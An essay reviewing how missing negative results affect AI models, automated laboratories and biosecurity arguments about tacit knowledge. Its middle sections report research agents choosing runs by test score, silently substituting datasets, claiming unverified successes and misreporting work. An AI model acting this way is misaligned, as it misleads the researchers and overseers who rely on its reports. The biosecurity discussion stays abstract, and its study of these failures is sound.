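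(0.8 / 0.2 × 1/9) / (1 + 0.8 / 0.2 × 1/9) ≈ 31 per cent

A user who didn't make this correction would get an overoptimistic answer even from a model trained specifically to be calibrated, and publication bias would not be the cause.

Better probabilities did help with choosing experiments. The team had models pick which of 16 results to look at first, and measured how many bits of uncertainty about the hypothesis the result removed (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). Models prompted to choose gained at most 0.062 bits on average. Using Ibis0's probabilities to calculate which result would be most informative gained 0.155 bits, about two and a half times as much. When asked to choose directly, Ibis0 did no better than the other models. An agent deciding which suspected failure to check first should therefore calculate which check would be most informative.

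### Approving weak plans and overstating results

A model can also overestimate success when it reviews a plan, simulates an experiment or reports what happened. The evidence is stronger for these tasks, although most of it comes from outside biology.

For *SoundnessBench* (2026), Ho, Liu and colleagues extracted 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and removed the results. Twelve language models judged whether each proposal's methods were sound. They approved 92 per cent of the proposals that the conference's reviewers had rated highly for soundness, but also 74 per cent of those with low ratings. Since the reviewers had seen the results, Ho and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 65 per cent of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

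A stricter prompt reversed the error. Told to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved only 20 per cent of the weak proposals but also only 36 per cent of the good ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. If the original approvals had come from a settled belief that most research works, one sentence in the instructions should not have changed them so much. The models seem to have had trouble telling good plans from bad ones, and the prompt largely determined which way they guessed. A sound plan can also produce a null result, so approving too many plans isn't quite the same as expecting too much success.

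Language models can also produce effects that people did not show. Some researchers have models play the participants in psychology experiments, then analyse the answers as if they came from people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of published main effects. However, the simulated effects were often larger than the real ones, and some were significant where the original study had found no significant effect.

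Inherited optimism could explain this if the model has learned what results psychologists usually report and answers accordingly. This could also happen if simulated participants vary less than real people do. Researchers usually judge a difference between two groups against the variation within them, so a small difference looks large when everybody in a group gives nearly the same answer. The original null results may also have been wrong, especially if the studies were small.

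Research agents have also reported success after their own experiments failed. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts to have agents carry out research and write it up. Even when the results showed obvious failures, the agents wrote about the few positive signs, partly because they relied on summary files from earlier steps and did not check the raw logs. This is a serious problem if agents are meant to supply missing negative results, because an agent that misreports its failures leaves more of those results unreported.

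#### Summaries that go too far

The most detailed evidence concerns summaries. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries had broadened the conclusions by dropping quantities to describe a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. Changing "most of the patients improved" to "patients improve", for example, does the first two.

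The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in summaries by human experts. Chauhan estimated how AI systems amplify bias using a range of 26 to 73 per cent, which comes from three of the worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The Claude models overgeneralised least, and their summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary. Reducing the randomness of the models' output to zero cut the odds by 76 per cent. All these models date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better or worse.

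Overgeneralising differs from optimism because it can happen to negative findings too. If a paper reports that a drug did not shrink tumours in eight mice, a model might write that the drug does not shrink tumours. Leaving out the sample size can mislead someone collecting failures as much as leaving out the failure, because it makes an inconclusive result look conclusive. An agent that read only the summary might wrongly advise a laboratory to abandon the drug.

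### Is the literature to blame?

Some AI systems expect or report too much success in some tasks and others too little, but none of these studies traces the errors to missing negative results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* attributes excessive optimism to a different stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the ones that people prefer. If raters like agreeable and encouraging answers, a model will learn to give such answers regardless of what it has read in journals. By contrast, Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, found excessive caution in Claude Opus 4.6 and other forecasting agents, and suggests that training models not to be overconfident may have caused it.

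Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure the effect of this later training. They gave 16 models 60 scenarios from ordinary life, such as someone taking an exam, and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. The two should add up to 100 per cent. Their score is

chance of success + chance of failure − 100

and they interpret a positive score as optimism. By this measure 14 models were optimistic, with scores of about 4 to 17 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic, at about −5 and −8.

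But the score does not distinguish optimism from pessimism. A model that puts success at 80 per cent and failure at 35 per cent scores +15, and so does one that puts success at 35 per cent and failure at 80 per cent. A model that gives a hopeless plan a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of failure scores zero. A positive score therefore shows that a model tends to overstate whichever outcome the question mentions. This is still useful to know, because someone who asks an agent only "will this work?" may get a higher estimate of success than someone who also asks "will this fail?" and compares the answers.

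Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 models before and after the later training. Six had positive scores beforehand and five had negative ones. The training lowered the scores of all five Qwen models and raised the scores of all four Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. Whatever the scores mean, this training can evidently change a model's probabilities a great deal, and in different directions for different developers' models. So if a chatbot is too optimistic about experiments, that alone would not show that it learned the optimism from journals.

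Lee suggests a way to test whether publication bias makes models expect too much success. Researchers would measure the bias in several medical fields by comparing the share of positive papers with the share of trials that actually succeeded, then check whether models make larger errors in the more biased fields. But the actual success rate would affect both measurements. Suppose 90 per cent of papers are positive in two fields, but 40 per cent of trials succeed in one and 10 per cent in the other. The gaps between papers and trials are 50 and 80 points. A model that had never read a paper and answered 50 per cent to everything would be wrong by 10 points in the first field and 40 in the second. Its errors would be larger in the more biased field even though publication bias had not affected it.

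Researchers could test whether missing failures make a model overestimate success by training one copy on a field's published papers and another on the same papers plus the field's unpublished failures. They would then give both copies the same further training and have each estimate the probability of success for every attempt in a complete record. If the second copy's estimates were lower and more accurate, the missing failures would be at least partly responsible for the first copy's overestimates. The experiment needs a field in which someone has recorded every attempt, as in the logs of an automated crystallisation centre.

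## Can automated laboratories and large screens supply the missing failures?

Automated crystallisation centres have complete records because their equipment logs every drop, whether it fails or succeeds. If robots can run many other kinds of experiment in this way, biologists could produce new records of failure and may not need to recover those that earlier laboratories left in notebooks.

Whether this makes sense depends on the cost of a search compared with the cost of an experiment. Lee describes the file drawer as a reasonable response to a time when finding somebody else's failure cost more than trying the same thing again, and argues that language models have reversed this by making searches cheap. But automation makes trying again cheaper too. If p is the chance that a search finds a record good enough to make the experiment unnecessary, a laboratory should search first when

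cost of search < p × cost of experiment

If an agent's search costs $5 and has a 10 per cent chance of finding such a record, it is worth running before any experiment that costs more than $50. If so few failures are public that the chance is only 1 per cent, the threshold rises to $500. The cancer replications cost about $53,000 each, far more than either threshold, while a single crystallisation drop costs far less. Newly generated failures can therefore replace old records most easily where tests are cheap and standard.

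### Screens that keep every result

A large screen tests every item on a list in the same way, so nobody decides afterwards which results are worth writing up. Two of the datasets behind the hypothesis benchmark described earlier, DepMap and Tahoe-100M, come from such screens. For DepMap, researchers disable genes in cancer cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and score how much each loss slows the cells' growth. Tahoe-100M is a drug screen.

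These screens produce a number for every combination, and analysts apply a fixed rule to sort the numbers into successes and failures. Igoe and colleagues count a cell line as dependent on a gene if the gene's score is −0.5 or lower and the estimated probability of dependency is at least 50 per cent. (A score of 0 is typical of genes that cells can do without, and −1 of genes that nearly all cells need.) They accept a claim that a drug raises a gene's activity if the rise is more than about 41 per cent and the adjusted p-value is below 0.05. They count claims that don't meet these thresholds as unsupported.

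This label mixes null results with inconclusive ones. It covers both a drug that left a gene's activity unchanged in a precise measurement and one that seemed to double it in a measurement too noisy to reach significance. Anyone with the original numbers can tell the two apart, but not if a laboratory reports only that something "didn't work".

For a single gene, a negative result from a screen may be about as informative as an ordinary experiment. Imagine that 10 per cent of genes matter to a cell line, and that the screen detects 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. The likelihood ratio of a negative result is

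0.98 / 0.20 = 4.9

which is close to the 4.75 for the registered experiment in the earlier example. The chance that the gene doesn't matter rises from 90 to about 98 per cent. The screen's advantage is that it provides this evidence for thousands of genes at once.

Some negative results will still be misleading. Disabling a gene may have no effect because a second gene does the same job, or because the edit didn't work. Igoe and colleagues left out hypotheses whose results mostly reflected technical artefacts, so even a complete record needs some cleaning before a model can learn from it.

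### What failures add to a model

The best-known attempt to learn from old failures comes from chemistry. Alexander Norquist's laboratory at Haverford College in Pennsylvania had spent a decade making crystalline solids called templated vanadium selenites. According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, the team compiled nearly 4,000 of its reactions, including many failures that nobody had digitised, and used them to train a model to predict whether a new reaction would work. Paul Raccuglia and colleagues published the results in 2016. According to ChemistryViews, 89 per cent of the reactions the model recommended succeeded, compared with 78 per cent of those chosen by experienced chemists.

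Because that comparison was between a model and people, it doesn't show how much worse the model would have been without the failures. The model clearly needed some, since one trained only on successes could have scored perfectly on its training data by predicting success every time. Likewise, if Igoe and colleagues had trained Ibis0, their model for estimating probabilities, only on true hypotheses, it would have learned to answer 100 per cent.

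Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, come closer to measuring what failures contribute. They started with a language model trained on reactions from US patents to predict the product of a chemical reaction. They then trained it further on a narrow family of reactions in which the main difficulty is predicting where on a molecule a new atom will attach. One version of the training data had 220 successful reactions and another had 22. Both also had 748 failures, in which the atom was in the wrong place.

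Ordinary training used only the successes. To use the failures as well, the team trained a separate classifier to tell successes from failures, then used reinforcement learning to reward the language model for predictions that the classifier scored as likely successes. The table shows how often each model predicted the right product.

| Successful reactions in training | Trained on successes only | Trained with the 748 failures as well |
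|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, ordinary training did not improve the model at all, while the method that used failures raised its accuracy by 3.6 points. That is about six more correct answers on a test set of only 164 reactions, and the results varied by one or two points depending on how the team divided the data. With 220 successes, the method that used failures did worse than ordinary training. The two methods differ in more than their use of failures, so the table doesn't show exactly how much the failures contributed.

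Adding 198 successes improved ordinary training by nearly 14 points, while adding 748 failures improved it by less than four. This may be because each success provides more information. If a reaction has six equally likely products, learning the right one removes log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, of uncertainty. Learning that one particular product is wrong removes only log₂ (6/5), or 0.26 bits, so failures are valuable mainly because there are so many of them.

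The 748 failures also came from a program that predicts where reactions occur, not from failed experiments. Toniato and colleagues repeated the test with real screening data, counting a yield below 1 per cent as a failure. Learning from these failures, which most chemists would have discarded, brought modest gains when successes were scarce. Accuracy on the validation data rose from 61.0 to 64.4 per cent. On the test data, where the correct product only had to be among the model's top ten predictions, it rose from 42.7 to 44.1 per cent.

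Lee also cites a generative model that improved using only failed attempts at tasks where success was extremely rare. A similar approach might work for a protein that nobody has managed to crystallise, but no one has shown this in biology.

Protein engineering would be a good place to repeat Toniato's comparison. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of variants of one protein and measure how well each works, so they record the failures as well as the successes. A team could train one model on the full set and another on only the working variants, then use each model to design new variants and make them. The result would be easier to interpret than the Haverford one because the training sets would differ only in whether they included failures.

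### Laboratories run by AI

In an AI-run laboratory, an agent chooses each experiment after seeing the results of the last, so it can use a failure immediately, whereas a screen works through a fixed list. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes Coscientist, an early system that combined GPT-4 with document search, computer code and laboratory automation. Coscientist's published evaluation covered six tasks, including improving the conditions for a common type of palladium-catalysed reaction. People chose the goals and tools, and experts still had to judge whether a procedure made scientific sense.

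*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists seven systems that use language models for research, and only one, Robin, works in biomedicine. Robin looks for possible treatments, and human researchers test its hypotheses in the laboratory over repeated rounds.

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (October 2026) describes a physics laboratory in which GPT-6 acted as principal investigator, Claude Fable 5 ran the instruments, and other models wrote proposals, did calculations and managed the work. People built the apparatus and set limits on its voltage and power. Before each search for new ideas, the agents received a list of the mechanisms that earlier projects had explored and were told to avoid them.

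In *AutoScientists*, a Harvard system for long-running computational research, agents also log their successes and failures in a shared record so that others don't repeat them. Human laboratories have notebooks, but few scientists read all the old ones before starting a project.

A list of failed ideas can do harm if it doesn't explain why each one failed. Suppose a laboratory tests 200 ideas, 40 of them sound, and a quarter of the tests on sound ideas fail for technical reasons. Its list of 170 failures will include ten sound ideas, which an agent told to avoid everything on the list would never retest. Each entry should therefore give the suspected cause of failure and what would justify another attempt, such as a new batch of protein.

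None of these projects is a good guide to how many failures an automated biology laboratory could supply, because a few successful demonstrations can't provide a base rate. To make a good estimate possible, the laboratory's operators would have to publish the number of experiments, the share that failed for each reason, the cost per experiment and the full logs.

### Failures that robots can't easily replace

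Robots do little to speed up experiments that have to wait for an organism to grow or age. A study of whether a drug lengthens the lives of mice takes two or three years however many machines the laboratory owns. Cost is another obstacle, since a thousand experiments at the cancer project's average price would come to $53 million. Repeating the unreported animal work at Utrecht would require about 4,100 more animals, which would be hard to justify while the original results may still be on file.

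Even a fast, cheap screen has to leave most conditions untested. Trying 1,000 additives at five concentrations, four temperatures and five levels of acidity would take 100,000 drops. A laboratory that tests each additive once covers 1 per cent of those combinations. The DepMap and Tahoe-100M results come from cancer cells growing in dishes, and a gene that makes no difference there may be essential in a living animal.

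The equipment also limits which failures a laboratory can produce. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that an automated laboratory may be well integrated but capable of only a few physical tasks, or dexterous but hard to connect to an agent. Moving liquids between small wells is easy to automate, whereas dissecting a fly's brain is not, so new records will probably contain many more failures from liquid handling than from dissection.

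Failures from one machine may share a cause. Suppose tests of a working additive fail 40 per cent of the time for technical reasons. If each test goes wrong independently, three failures in a row would happen 6 per cent of the time, and their likelihood ratio would be 1 / 0.064, or about 16. If the cause is a faulty nozzle that spoils every drop, three failures are as likely as one and the ratio stays at 2.5. Another thousand drops from the same robot wouldn't raise the ratio, but it would rise if another laboratory had recorded a failure years ago with different equipment and a different batch of protein.

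New experiments also can't show what other people have already tried. An agent still needs to know that to interpret the absence of published results on additives it hasn't tested.

### A new file drawer?

Computer experiments avoid many of these limits, and agents already run them in large numbers. But when repeating an experiment takes almost no effort, it is easy to run it many times and report only the best attempt. For example, if an agent sets up 20 identical plates of 100 drops, and each drop has a 20 per cent chance of producing a crystal, its best plate will have 27 or 28 crystals on average. If the agent leaves the other 19 plates unreported, it exaggerates the success rate by more than a third.

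Luo and colleagues tested whether two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose results in this way. Both can take a machine-learning project from an idea to a written paper. The researchers invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the agents could not have seen it before. Machine-learning researchers develop a program on training and validation data, then measure its performance once on separate test data. Picking the version with the best test score defeats the purpose of keeping that data separate.

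From each of 20 projects, the team took five versions, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so the version with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. An agent that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

| Version chosen | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
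| Best in training, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best in training, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst in training, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores strongly influenced both agents. In nearly half of its trials, The AI Scientist v2 chose the version that had done worst in development because that version now had the best test score.

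NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* gives a harsher account, based on a talk by Nihar Shah, one of the three researchers. It reports that the agents ran an experiment several times, reported only the best outcome and hid the rest, and that they fabricated results when experiments went badly. The paper's findings are narrower. The agents selected work by its test score and sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset without disclosing this in their final paper. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the agents deliberately chose flattering measures of performance. "Hiding" implies an intention to deceive, but a scoring rule that nobody thought through could leave out the same runs, and readers lose the failures in either case.

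Those two systems used models from 2025 or earlier, but the problem persists. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of what they were doing. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the researcher removed the effect of this improper selection.

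#### False successes and premature failures

A failure also goes unrecorded when an agent reports it as a success. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which an agent claimed to have succeeded at all eight of its tasks, but none of the successes could be verified. Adding compulsory checks to the system eliminated the gap between claimed and verified successes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted 339 inaccurate claims by programming agents and found that 69.3 per cent overstated success. In one of the smaller errors, an agent added four items to a to-do list but reported that the list had grown from 6 items to 14. These figures don't measure how often agents make false claims.

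The opposite mistake is to give up too soon. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to investigate the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents proposed some directions that experts found impressive, then dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. When reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings. Both runs ended with more than half of their model-usage budget unspent. If agents like these recorded each abandoned idea as "tried, did not work", the record would fill up with technical failures that look like null results.

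#### The 936 studies

The largest public test so far ran from August to November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints. Thirty-five laboratories chose broad themes and budgets, and their agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and produced 936 studies. All the work was computational, much of it about language models. Times Higher Education reports that in the groups the agents formed, they commonly withdrew mistaken claims before publication and acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones. That is a much better record than most human fields have.

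But the agents also "frequently overstated null findings" when reviewers judged only the text of a paper. An agent can be open about a null result and still claim too much for it. If agents test 100 ideas, of which 20 work, with 30 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, they will miss 14 of the ideas that work and correctly find nothing for 76 of the others. If they report all 90 as "no effect", about one report in six will be wrong. With 80 per cent power, it would be one in twenty.

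*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that two AI judges rated how well 202 of the agents' papers kept their claims in line with the evidence. The papers averaged 9.32 out of 10, compared with 7.23 for comparable human preprints. The judges worked from text, so they could have missed the same errors as the text-only reviewers. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports a stricter check of important criticisms that reviewers had raised. Rerunning the code and examining the data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. These cases had already attracted criticism, so the error rate for all 936 studies is probably lower than one half.

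The agents' failures may also cover little new ground. Times Higher Education reports that 20 per cent of the agents' studies introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 per cent of the human papers. Without human direction, the agents tended to test small variations on existing benchmarks. A laboratory with a thousand such failures would learn a lot about a few well-studied ideas but almost nothing about others.

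#### Keeping the logs

The project's organisers released the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat messages, so other researchers can look for failures that the papers misdescribe. Luo and colleagues tested how much such material helps. They gave a language model 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without, and asked it to identify the faulty ones. It was right 51 per cent of the time from the papers alone, which is about chance, and 74 per cent of the time with the logs and code.

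With access to logs and code, the tool caught 67 per cent of projects with selective reporting, up from 32 per cent without them, but it also wrongly flagged 27 per cent of sound projects. If one project in five had this fault, only about 38 per cent of the flagged projects would actually have it. A journal could use such a tool to decide which papers to examine, but not to reject papers automatically.

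Even a bare count of runs would help. A reader who knows that an agent set up 20 plates can account for results that went unreported, much as a registry entry shows that an unpublished study exists. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, goes further and reports every run of an agent that chooses its own research questions: 13 development runs, then five that each produced a finished paper. A reviewer model from a different developer reran each study from its records before the agent revised the paper. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* covers four projects, but only the one that succeeded became a conference paper. The three failures are public because the researchers chose to write about them separately.

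### Who will own the new failures?

Companies may have more reason to keep failures private now that failures can improve a model. They already keep some as trade secrets, and a record of a million inactive compounds could also help a company make better predictions than its competitors. This is an inference from the chemistry results. There is little public evidence about how much failure data companies hold, or whether AI has led them to guard it more closely.

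Toniato and colleagues report that existing collections of failed reactions are often inaccessible or unreadable by computers. Lee wants more failures published but acknowledges not addressing intellectual property and competitive risk. If companies own most automated laboratories, these laboratories could record far more failures than human scientists ever did without many of them becoming public.

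The Haverford chemists put their database online and hoped that other laboratories would add their own failed reactions, Raber reported in *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions*. An academic group studying vanadium selenites probably had little to lose by sharing its data, but a drug company with a large database of failed compounds would have much more to lose.

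## Does the missing record hinder misuse of biology with AI?

Researchers lose time repeating failures that other laboratories did not publish. People who want to misuse biology may lose time in the same way, and the missing record would then provide some unintended protection.

Suppose someone with little laboratory experience asks an AI system how to carry out a harmful project. The system has learned mainly from papers about what worked, so it recommends approaches that look good in print. Experts know some of these are dead ends because they or their colleagues tried them, but they never published the results. The newcomer doesn't know the experts, so they repeat the failures one at a time. Every failure uses up money, materials and weeks of work, and some people would give up.

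The yeast enzyme can serve as a harmless numerical example. Suppose crystallising it involves five choices, and for each one the literature suggests six options that look equally good, of which only one works. An outsider who tries the options in random order needs an average of 3.5 tests per choice, or 17.5 in all. An insider who has heard about four of the five dead ends for each choice has two options left and needs an average of 1.5 tests per choice, or 7.5 in all. If each test takes two weeks, the outsider needs an average of 35 weeks and the insider 15.

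Ten extra tests only cause a delay, but a delay can stop somebody who runs out of money or patience. With a budget of 15 tests, the outsider would finish only 31 per cent of the time, while the insider, who never needs more than ten, would always finish.

### What has to be true

The missing record hinders a newcomer only if the unreported failures lie on the route the newcomer would take and knowing about them would change what the newcomer does next. If an easier route avoids all of these failures, not knowing about them does not hinder the newcomer.

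To hinder misuse, the failures also have to be missing, not just hard to find. A beginner would probably overlook a dead end recorded in a thesis or a supplementary spreadsheet. AI agents have been poor at searching supplements too, but they are improving, so this barrier may not last.

An unpublished failure is unlikely to be both relevant to a newcomer and missing from the public record. If many laboratories have run into it, it is likely to matter to a newcomer, but somebody has probably mentioned it in a forum or a thesis. If only one laboratory knows about it, it is more likely to be missing, but others are less likely to encounter it. Secret state weapons programmes may be an exception, since many people there could have met the same failure without being free to publish it.

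Finally, neither AI advice nor trial and error can easily replace the record. In the enzyme example, suppose an AI system uses general chemistry to rule out three of the five dead ends at each choice. The three remaining options take an average of two tests per choice, or ten in all. The outsider gains three-quarters of the insider's advantage without seeing any unpublished failures. But if the system rules out the one option that works, the outsider may never finish.

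### Missing records and missing skill

Writers on biosecurity often merge this argument with a broader one about tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera's essay on AI and biological weapons, describes a large gap between having instructions and carrying them out, which biologists fill with intuitions from repetition, mentorship and "thousands of small failures".

Only some of those failures are part of the missing record. Olvera reports that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before they can transfer a liquid properly. The failed attempts improve the student's technique, but a list of them would not help the next student. An example of a useful record is a note that a certain additive made the protein clump.

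Each of the two kinds of ignorance increases the number of tests the other adds. Suppose poor technique spoils half of a beginner's tests, so that an option that works appears to fail half the time. The beginner cycles through the remaining options in the same order until one succeeds. The table shows the average number of tests needed for all five choices.

| | No private failures known | Four of five dead ends known |
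|---|---|---|
| Good technique | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Poor technique | 47.5 | 17.5 |

Without the record, a skilled worker needs ten extra tests and a clumsy one needs 30. A clumsy worker with the record needs as many tests as a skilled worker without it. A study that finds only that novices struggle therefore can't show whether they struggle because they lack skill or because they lack the record.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and colleagues, 2026), by scientists at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, makes a similar distinction, dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down, or has written down somewhere obscure. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as muscle memory, and "communal" knowledge belongs to a group whose members work together. Unpublished negative results are mostly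 of the weak kind.

The scientists also estimate that a beginner needs weeks to months to learn to recognise common failures with documented fixes, and years to learn to diagnose undocumented ones. These estimates are based on their own experience, not measurements, but they suggest that writing failures down could make a large difference. However, some of the undocumented failures will be new to everyone, so no laboratory has a record of them to publish.

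Despite those estimates, Jia and colleagues think inexperience is weak protection. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which hundreds of thousands of people have. If they are right, the missing record protects little, because the failures that take years to learn about may not matter.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The best-known case for a barrier comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from two former state weapons programmes. On the Hear This Idea podcast, in the episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she recalls asking one of the scientists whether a terrorist group could make a weapon. He said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he thought of something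 else the group would have to know, or someone else it would need, at each stage. By the end he had decided it wasn't so simple. Scientists from the other programme changed their minds in the same way.

The interviews suggest experts forget how much they know, so they would probably leave much of it out of anything they wrote. But being asked to list each stage's requirements would make almost any project seem harder, including one a beginner could manage. The programmes also had far more ambitious goals than a lone attacker might have.

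Ouagrham-Gormley also cites how long the work took. Accomplished civilian scientists at one institute needed about five years to learn the specialised work, even with experienced people training them. Scientists in the other programme told her it took about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes a production site that received detailed instructions and samples from the institute that had designed the work. The staff could not reproduce it until the designers came to work beside them, much as the Glasgow physicists needed their visitor from Moscow. Adapting the work to local equipment and conditions then took three more years of experiments, for a total of five years.

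This case gives a rough limit on how much time a complete record could have saved. Most of the three years of adaptation went on problems that arose at the new site, so the designers had no list of failures that would have solved them. That leaves about two years in which the site lacked something the designers knew. Some of it may have been a record of what didn't work, and the rest was skill. Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't separate the two, so her evidence supports lack of expertise as a barrier much better than it supports lack of recorded failures.

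Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, agrees that people have often overlooked tacit knowledge, and calls the move from computer to laboratory a significant "pinch point". But Sundaram also asks whether AI-assisted training, automation and standard methods could lower this barrier, citing Revill and Jefferson's 2013 paper *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*. Lack of practical skill may therefore become less of an obstacle to misuse even if nobody publishes more negative results.

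#### Can everything be put into words?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the think tank RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that faith in tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security. They break technical projects down into "elements of success", such as getting materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a language model can describe these elements in words. They discussed a test case with three models from 2024 and judged the models' guidance accurate.

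The RAND paper also describes a lone attacker who had no scientific training but learned difficult chemistry from online sources. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay about the paper, points out that he repeatedly had to deal with unexpected problems rather than simply follow instructions, and that persistence made up for his lack of training. His case is evidence that trial and error can replace a missing record, at least in chemistry. Living organisms vary more than chemicals do, so the same persistence might achieve less in biology.

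The case is also biased toward success, as journals are. It became well known because the attacker succeeded, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up. One success shows that such a project is possible but is little evidence of how often such attempts succeed. The conversations with models have a different weakness, because an accurate description of a procedure doesn't show that a beginner could carry it out.

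Ouagrham-Gormley replies that defenders of this view define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of tips that an expert could write down. Some skills are unconscious, so people can't put them into words, and some knowledge belongs to a team and is lost when its members separate. She adds that AI instructions can contain serious errors that an untrained user couldn't spot.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. The essay describes the RAND view as holding that knowledge stops being tacit as soon as somebody puts it into words. Under that definition, successful AI advice could never count as the transfer of tacit knowledge, because it would only show that the knowledge had not been tacit.

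The missing record of failures matters most if Brent and McKelvey are right that all the necessary knowledge can be written down. An AI system still couldn't repeat what nobody has written, so the missing record could remain a barrier after the rest of the tacit knowledge barrier had gone. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right instead, a beginner with every failed experiment on file would still lack most of what the work requires.

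### The trial of 153 novices

The largest public experiment on this subject is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled a workflow with both beneficial and harmful uses. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without their safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

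Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent range 0.74 to 2.62). The main result is inconclusive because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

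The trial provides almost no evidence about whether the missing record of failed experiments hinders misuse. Neither group received a record of what other laboratories had tried, so the effect of having one is unknown. Participants had the materials and equipment they needed and could attempt each task as often as they liked, but novices seldom completed the whole sequence in eight weeks. The low success rate could reflect poor technique, bad advice or a lack of time.

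In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND tried to separate some of these causes by reading the participants' conversations with the AI models alongside their laboratory notebooks. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had made the right choices at the planning stage of one task, but only 12 completed it. A lack of hands-on skill therefore seemed to have stopped most of them.

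According to the notebooks, in their last attempts only 29 of the 56 people followed a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41 per cent of those with a workable plan, compared with 21 per cent of all 56. People who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well with a correct plan. But some of what had looked like a lack of skill was evidently due to wrong AI advice.

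Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. The researchers expect that a new trial could show more uplift. The mistakes they describe were in planning from information that the participants already had, so correcting them didn't require records of unpublished failures.

No trial of this size appears to have tested the newest models. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the people who helped to set up the novice trial attributes this gap more to a shortage of staff who can organise such studies than to their cost. The novice trial took four people more than a year.

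### Tests of knowledge that is hard to find in print

Written tests are much quicker to run. The best-known one in this area, the Virology Capabilities Test, describes failed experiments and asks for the most likely cause of each failure. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, the test covers information that may not appear in any academic paper, including what scientists learn from more experienced colleagues. Experts with doctorates scored 22.1 per cent on average in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent.

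The Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models had reached 55 to 61 per cent by 2026. Novices who used AI scored only 28 per cent in a study published that February. They may have had older models, but people also get less out of a model when they don't know what to ask or which answer to trust.

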